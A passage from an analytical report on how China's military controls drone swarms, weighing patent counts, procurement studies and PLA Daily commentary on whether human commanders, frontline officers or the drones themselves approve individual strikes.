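*Integrated monitoring system and method for multi-UAV-oriented ground station task flight* combines mission control with flight control so that one operator's workstation can control several drones. Crews of large military drones often divide this work between a pilot and a sensor operator. Combining the jobs requires fewer people, but the operator may be busy flying when a target needs checking. An operator who watches eight drones in turn for five seconds each returns to any one of them every 40 seconds, and a truck moving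 at 10 meters per second travels 400 meters in that time.

In these patents, particular nodes handle planning, communication and monitoring. A ground station that manages a formation would be a convenient place to approve strikes, but managing the formation doesn't require the authority to approve them. The same is true of an invention for sharing data among drones.

### Newer counts and a patent on choosing targets

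The Wall Street Journal reported a more recent count on 24 January 2026. According to *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, a summary on the Latvian news site Inbox.lv, Chinese defense companies, military institutes and universities with military ties have accounted for at least 930 published patent filings on swarm intelligence since the beginning of 2022, compared with about 60 for the United States. DroneXL (2026) repeats the comparison and adds that patents do not amount to success in battle.

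The Journal's 930 and Stewart's 160 don't form a trend. "Swarm intelligence" can cover ground robots and general-purpose software as well as drones, and the Journal's period starts in 2022, while Stewart counted whatever was live by March 2023. The 930 filings average about 19 a month over the four years to January 2026. The total doesn't show how many of the inventions use consensus, so Stewart's ranking can't be assumed to apply to them.

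The ratio of more than 15 to 1 is not a reliable measure of China's relative ability to build swarms. Chinese universities have long had incentives to file patents in large numbers, whereas an American company may keep an invention as a trade secret or work under a classified contract. Ditter judged in July 2025 that China had largely lagged the leading militaries in research on autonomous swarms.

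The Journal also described an effort by engineers at one of China's top military-linked universities to simulate clashes between drone swarms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2026). The engineers studied how hawks select prey and trained defending drones to single out and destroy the most vulnerable enemy aircraft. The attacking drones learned evasion from the behavior of pigeons. In a test with five drones on each side, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The work earned a patent in April 2024.

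The simulation identifies the enemy aircraft before the fight begins, so the drones choose only which to attack first. That is a narrower decision than picking out one truck on a village street. The hawks averaged about one kill a second, so a person who needed 15 seconds to check each target could not have approved any before the fight ended. In a real defense at that speed, an officer could approve or stop the whole engagement but would have to leave the choice of individual targets to the drones.

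Under the hawk rule, each defender attacks the most vulnerable intruder, so five defenders with the same information would all chase the same one. To spread out, they need a central planner, a leader that assigns targets, or messages telling one another which intruder each has taken.

The survey's count of offensive inventions may also leave out inventions like this one, because drones trained to defend against an attack could be classed as defensive even though their purpose is to select and destroy targets.

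### Why the PLA may still use centralized control

The patent survey covers the problems inventors wanted to solve, while the 2025 assessment covers how far the PLA has progressed. Stewart worked on both, so the difference between them does not come from rival analysts.

Patents can make distributed control look more widely used than it is, because an invention has to be new to earn a patent. Engineers already know how to make one computer send orders to many aircraft, as drone light shows do, so there is less to gain from filing on centralized control. Consensus, which means getting drones to agree over unreliable links, still has many unsolved problems. If every PLA swarm unit used centralized control while ten universities each filed two applications a year on consensus, and no one else filed, the record after three years would hold 60 applications on consensus and none on centralized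 control.

A swarm can also belong to both categories. An engineer could patent the Atlas drones' method of adjusting their positions as a consensus invention, while an analyst would still call Atlas centralized because of where its orders come from.

A newly invented control method also takes time to enter use, because engineers have to make it work on a production drone and units have to train with it. NUDT flew 21 drones with distributed coordination by 2019, but those were research flights on a test range.

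Chen and Stewart said only that centralized coordination was "probably" the current stage, and people outside the PLA can't inspect the software its units run. Later demonstrations are consistent with their judgment. Footage released in November 2025 showed operators controlling the GJ-11 from a ground cabin, and the Atlas broadcast of March 2026 showed one command vehicle. Neither rules out a more distributed swarm in service, because Chinese officials chose what to film.

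The judgment also covers only how the drones receive their tasks, and not who approves a strike.

Purchases are better evidence than patents of what the PLA expects to use, because the PLA has to pay for them. *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a study of Chinese military AI based on 2,857 defense contract award notices. They date from January 2023 to December 2024, so most appeared after Stewart's search ended. A contract for a ground station that serves several operators, or for radios that link drones directly to one another, would show more about how a unit controls its swarm than another patent on consensus.

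## What Chinese military writers say about who approves a strike

Patents and engineering papers rarely specify who approves an attack. Chinese officers discuss the question more openly in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Its contributors have insisted for years that a human commander makes the final decision. Since July 2026, some have also argued that commanders near the front should be able to strike without asking their superiors. The two positions are compatible, since a junior officer is also a human commander. But neither makes clear whether an officer must approve each attack by a swarm or may approve a whole mission in advance.

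### The commander's final decision

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that explicitly said the commander has final authority over operations that use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI also increased, from 967 to 2,513, so the number of such statements per hundred AI articles rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1.

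Lim counted keywords and phrases and did not interpret each article closely. One phrase was "human-in-the-loop", which on the Chinese scale can mean that people operate the machine, so some of the articles may be about who flies a drone rather than who approves its attacks.

Lim finds that the writers' most common reason for keeping a person in charge is that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. The Week (2025), an Indian magazine, reports other reasons from a PLA Daily article. One is that software is a "black box", so nobody can trace how it reached a wrong answer, but a commander who makes the final decision can guard against its errors. Another is that AI works within the limits of its algorithms, while people can respond to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses.

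These reasons do not all require the same amount of human control. An officer can take responsibility for a mission approved an hour earlier, as officers already do for planned artillery fire, so the responsibility argument allows delegation. The black-box argument requires more control, because recognition software can be right about one truck and wrong about the next, and a person has to check each target to catch the mistake.

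According to The Week, the PLA prefers a model in which humans plan and AI executes. The division is fairly clear at a headquarters, where software suggests three plans and the commander picks one, but it is ambiguous for a swarm. If the plan is to destroy the air defense radars in a valley, choosing each radar could count as part of the execution, in which case the software would choose the targets even though the commander made the final decision about the plan.

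*Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026), a short analysis for the US Army War College, describes an article specifically about swarms, published on 17 March 2026. McCauley reports that the article's writers consider people critical for strategic judgment, planning objectives and responding to sudden developments. They do not list approving individual strikes, though a bus stopping next to a target would count as a sudden development if someone saw it in time.

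### Too many drones, and orders they cannot read

The commander of a team of crewed and uncrewed vehicles has to operate one vehicle while revising the plan, dividing up tasks and correcting drones that stray from the plan. Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong of the PLA's National Defense University warned in PLA Daily on 20 April 2023 that doing all this by hand could overload the commander and lead to poor coordination, disorder and a failed mission.

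Zhao and Lü propose software that assesses the situation, suggests plans and replans when threats change, so that the commander can concentrate on high-level decisions and on confirming key events. They cite a foreign system that lets one air mission commander manage several drones and prompts the commander for confirmation when the mission reaches a key decision point. Their proposal is the clearest version of the view that a person should step in at the important moments while machines handle the rest. Zhao and Lü do not list the key events, so whoever designs the system decides whether a strike is one of them, though it seems an obvious candidate.

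They also want software that recognizes a commander's intent and turns it into instructions the drones can read. For example, an officer might order a team to keep a bridge open until noon, but a drone needs something like an area, a time limit and a list of objects to look for. The software would have to work out whether "keep open" includes attacking a truck driving toward the bridge. If a programmer settles that in advance, the programmer has partly decided what the drones are allowed to strike, and the officer may not know it.

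Another way to reduce the commander's workload is to give each unit only the control it needs. Zhao and Lü describe three levels: receiving data directly from a drone, controlling its payload, and controlling both its payload and its movements. They argue that a higher level is not always better. An artillery unit that fires at targets found by a long-range drone needs only the drone's data. A control station in the rear can keep flying the drone, so the person who decides to fire never controls it.

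Zhao and Lü think drones need more autonomy as well, because a crew that controls everything could not keep up with a fast, contested battle. They list holding formation, avoiding threats and carrying out orders from the crewed vehicle as the abilities drones need, but do not include choosing targets. They expect that the PLA will have to upgrade or redesign both the drones and the crewed vehicles to suit its command arrangements.

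### The pull toward autonomous swarms

Other official and military texts describe weapons that act much more independently. Kania's 2017 article for China Brief quotes the PLA's official 2011 dictionary, which defines intelligent weapons as ones that use AI to pursue, detect and destroy enemy targets autonomously. The definition doesn't mention human approval. But the entry only describes a type of weapon and doesn't authorize its use.

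Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng wrote in a 2025 study that uncrewed warfare is "set to become a primary mode of modern combat", but they also called for Party control over military operations to continue. The study is about political work, the Party's system for keeping the armed forces loyal. Gertz's *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare* summarizes it from a US Army translation.

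According to McCauley, the March 2026 swarm article bases its case for larger numbers on Lanchester's square law, under which a force's combat strength grows with the square of its size. A force of 200 drones would be four times as strong as a force of 100 equally good ones, and each drone in the smaller force would have to be four times as effective to match it.

The law assumes that every drone can keep attacking. If one officer has to spend 15 seconds checking each drone's target, the swarm can attack only four targets a minute whether it has 50 drones or 200, and the extra drones mostly replace losses. The PLA would need 50 officers to approve 200 attacks a minute. McCauley notes that reliance on human control could lessen the effect of autonomous systems, and that PLA writers' emphasis on people raises questions about how much autonomy the PLA will allow.

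PLA purchasing documents suggest a move toward more autonomy. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that three Georgetown University researchers found the PLA is developing swarms that can independently identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them. The documents describe what the drones should be able to do, and a commander could still require approval before each attack, just as a pilot needs permission to fire a missile that guides itself. CNA considers it unclear how autonomous PLA swarms have become.

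### The 2026 articles on frontline authority

The October and November commentaries that might apply to a J-20S crew are part of a series of at least four PLA Daily articles since 30 July 2026, according to DroneXL, citing the South China Morning Post. An earlier article, from 4 June, which Tang analyzed for China Brief in *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, makes a similar argument. The table lists the four articles whose dates and arguments are known.

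| Date (2026) | Argument | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Regulations should define what commanders may decide on the spot | Frontline commanders |
| 30 July | Dispersed units without current orders must decide for themselves, following their superior's intent | Dispersed units |
| 18 October | Authority should widen under sudden threat and narrow afterwards | Frontline units |
| 2 November | Ukrainian units strike without asking again, under authority given beforehand | Ukrainian units |

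The July commentary calls mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations". Mission command is the Western practice of giving subordinates an objective and letting them decide how to achieve it.

In their October commentary, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin complained that troops in recent conflicts had to seek approval "level by level" and missed opportunities. If three headquarters each take two minutes to approve an attack, a truck moving at 10 meters per second travels 3.6 kilometers before the answer arrives, compared with 1.2 kilometers if only one headquarters has to approve. They also argued that large, fixed command posts are easy to find and destroy, so a chain of approval that runs through them may break altogether.

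In their November article, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu wrote that time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower. The article ran on the paper's foreign-military page. Writers can safely praise a practice there without formally proposing it for the PLA, although Chinese readers can draw their own conclusions.

All four articles are about decisions made by people in units, so they are weak evidence about what a drone is allowed to decide. They are better evidence that PLA officers still have to ask permission more often than some of their colleagues want.

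### Whether the Party would let junior officers decide

US analysts doubt that the Party will let them. In a PLA unit, a Party committee oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. The "human commander" in the newspaper articles is therefore often two people and a committee, who cannot all meet before a target such as a truck drives away. Unless they let one officer act for them, they would have to approve a fast attack in advance.

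Fear and distrust add to the delay. Air University's *PLA Organization and Command Culture*, a US Air Force collection of research summaries, describes commanders who hesitate in urgent situations because the Party might admonish them. It also says that officers do not let sergeants make decisions, partly because some sergeants are not Party members. If a sergeant were operating a swarm, an officer would probably still have to approve each strike.

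Recent purges may have made officers more cautious. In January 2026 China's defense ministry announced investigations of two top commanders, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. By Lim's count, five of the six officers Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone. Lim points out that the PLA is running out of experienced commanders while insisting that they are irreplaceable.

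Some evidence also points to more initiative for PLA commanders. Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, see mission command appearing in special operations forces and on warships in distant waters, according to Air Force Times' *China’s military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns*. These units often operate far from their superiors, as a swarm's crew might. The dissertation *China’s Command Revolution* argues that the PLA can remain centrally controlled and still allow more initiative within limits. Tang expected the purges to strengthen demands for approval from superiors, but found that PLA Daily articles still left frontline commanders room to choose their methods.

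RAND (2026) expects the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely. That seems the best reading of the evidence, because even the October authors kept strategic and campaign-level operations under central command. A captain might be allowed to attack radars in one valley but not to decide whether to attack an American ship.

The PLA could also speed up decisions without trusting junior officers to make them. The National Guard Association of the United States (NGAUS) describes another option from the RAND study, "skip echelon" command, in which senior leaders bypass the chain of command and give orders directly to lower units. This would shorten the truck's head start from 3.6 kilometers to 1.2. However, a distant headquarters would need a working link to the unit at the front, and jamming could stop every approval at once.

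### Delegating to an officer or to a machine

Both kinds of delegation let a strike go ahead without a new order from above. Unlike drones acting on a stored permission, a captain with delegated authority can still reassess the target. The Party can also punish a captain who attacks the wrong vehicle. Because software cannot be punished, responsibility for a mistake by the drones falls on the people who set the software's limits or approved its use.

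The two can also replace each other. Suppose a swarm's captain is 10 kilometers from the drones and the brigade headquarters is 60 kilometers away. The table compares three rules when jamming breaks either link.

| Broken link | Captain must ask the brigade | Captain may approve | Drones may strike within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade to captain | No new strikes | Captain can still approve | Drones can still strike |
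| Captain to drones | No new strikes | No new strikes | Drones can still strike |

In the first case, letting the captain decide keeps a person in charge, so an army that trusts its captains has less need to let drones make the decision. Only in the second case does a commander who wants attacks to continue have to let the drones decide.

*The PLA and Mission Command* describes a strict, top-down force in which officers increasingly follow central orders and depend on automated decisions. The Georgetown researchers likewise report that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and want AI systems to help make up for it. Such leaders might prefer drones because senior officers can set a program's limits in Beijing and expect every drone to apply the same ones, whereas each captain may interpret an order differently. This is a reason to expect the PLA to be interested in delegating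 to drones, but it is not evidence that the PLA has done so, since most of the systems in question advise commanders and do not release weapons.

Others expect the Party to be cautious with machines as well. In the second part of Gertz's column, the analyst Arostegui predicts that mandatory political oversight and ethical reviews could slow PLA units in a fast conflict, while US and allied forces that give forward systems more autonomy act faster.

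Automation does not remove political influence either. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) warns that Chinese military AI may learn from intelligence that officials have filtered. The warning concerns planning tools, but anyone who used the same reports to set a swarm's limits would pass the errors on to every drone.

### Standing as doctrine

None of these articles is a regulation or an order to a swarm unit. Lim notes that nothing appears in PLA Daily without institutional authorization, so the PLA is willing to endorse the repeated claim that commanders decide, though this doesn't show what officers privately believe. The case for frontline authority carries less weight because it appears in only a handful of signed articles, one of which describes a foreign army.

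Doctrine in the strict sense is the PLA's system of operational regulations. Its top document is the joint operations outline, which the Central Military Commission issued for trial use in November 2020. According to the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao, a PLA Daily commentary described the outline as clarifying authority, responsibility and procedures, and as the main basis for joint operations and training. A rule about who may approve a strike would belong in this system, but the commentary, as Ming Pao reports it, covers the outline's purpose and mentions no rule on drones.

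Tang expects the ideas in the June 2026 article to appear in specific regulations that define on-the-spot authority and the area in which a unit may act. Higher headquarters would then set the objective, and units would choose their own tactics. Outsiders may find such changes hard to follow. Tang notes that in May 2026 PLA Daily restricted general readers to pages from 2026, so they can no longer read older articles in full.

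None of these writings gives a rule for a swarm that has lost its leader or its link. The July commentary comes closest, with its advice to dispersed units that receive no current orders. Officers can follow a superior's intent because they understand the purpose of the mission. To apply this advice to a swarm, someone would first have to turn that intent into limits the drones can read, including whether to attack or wait. The October piece covers units that lose their headquarters, but not drones that lose their unit.
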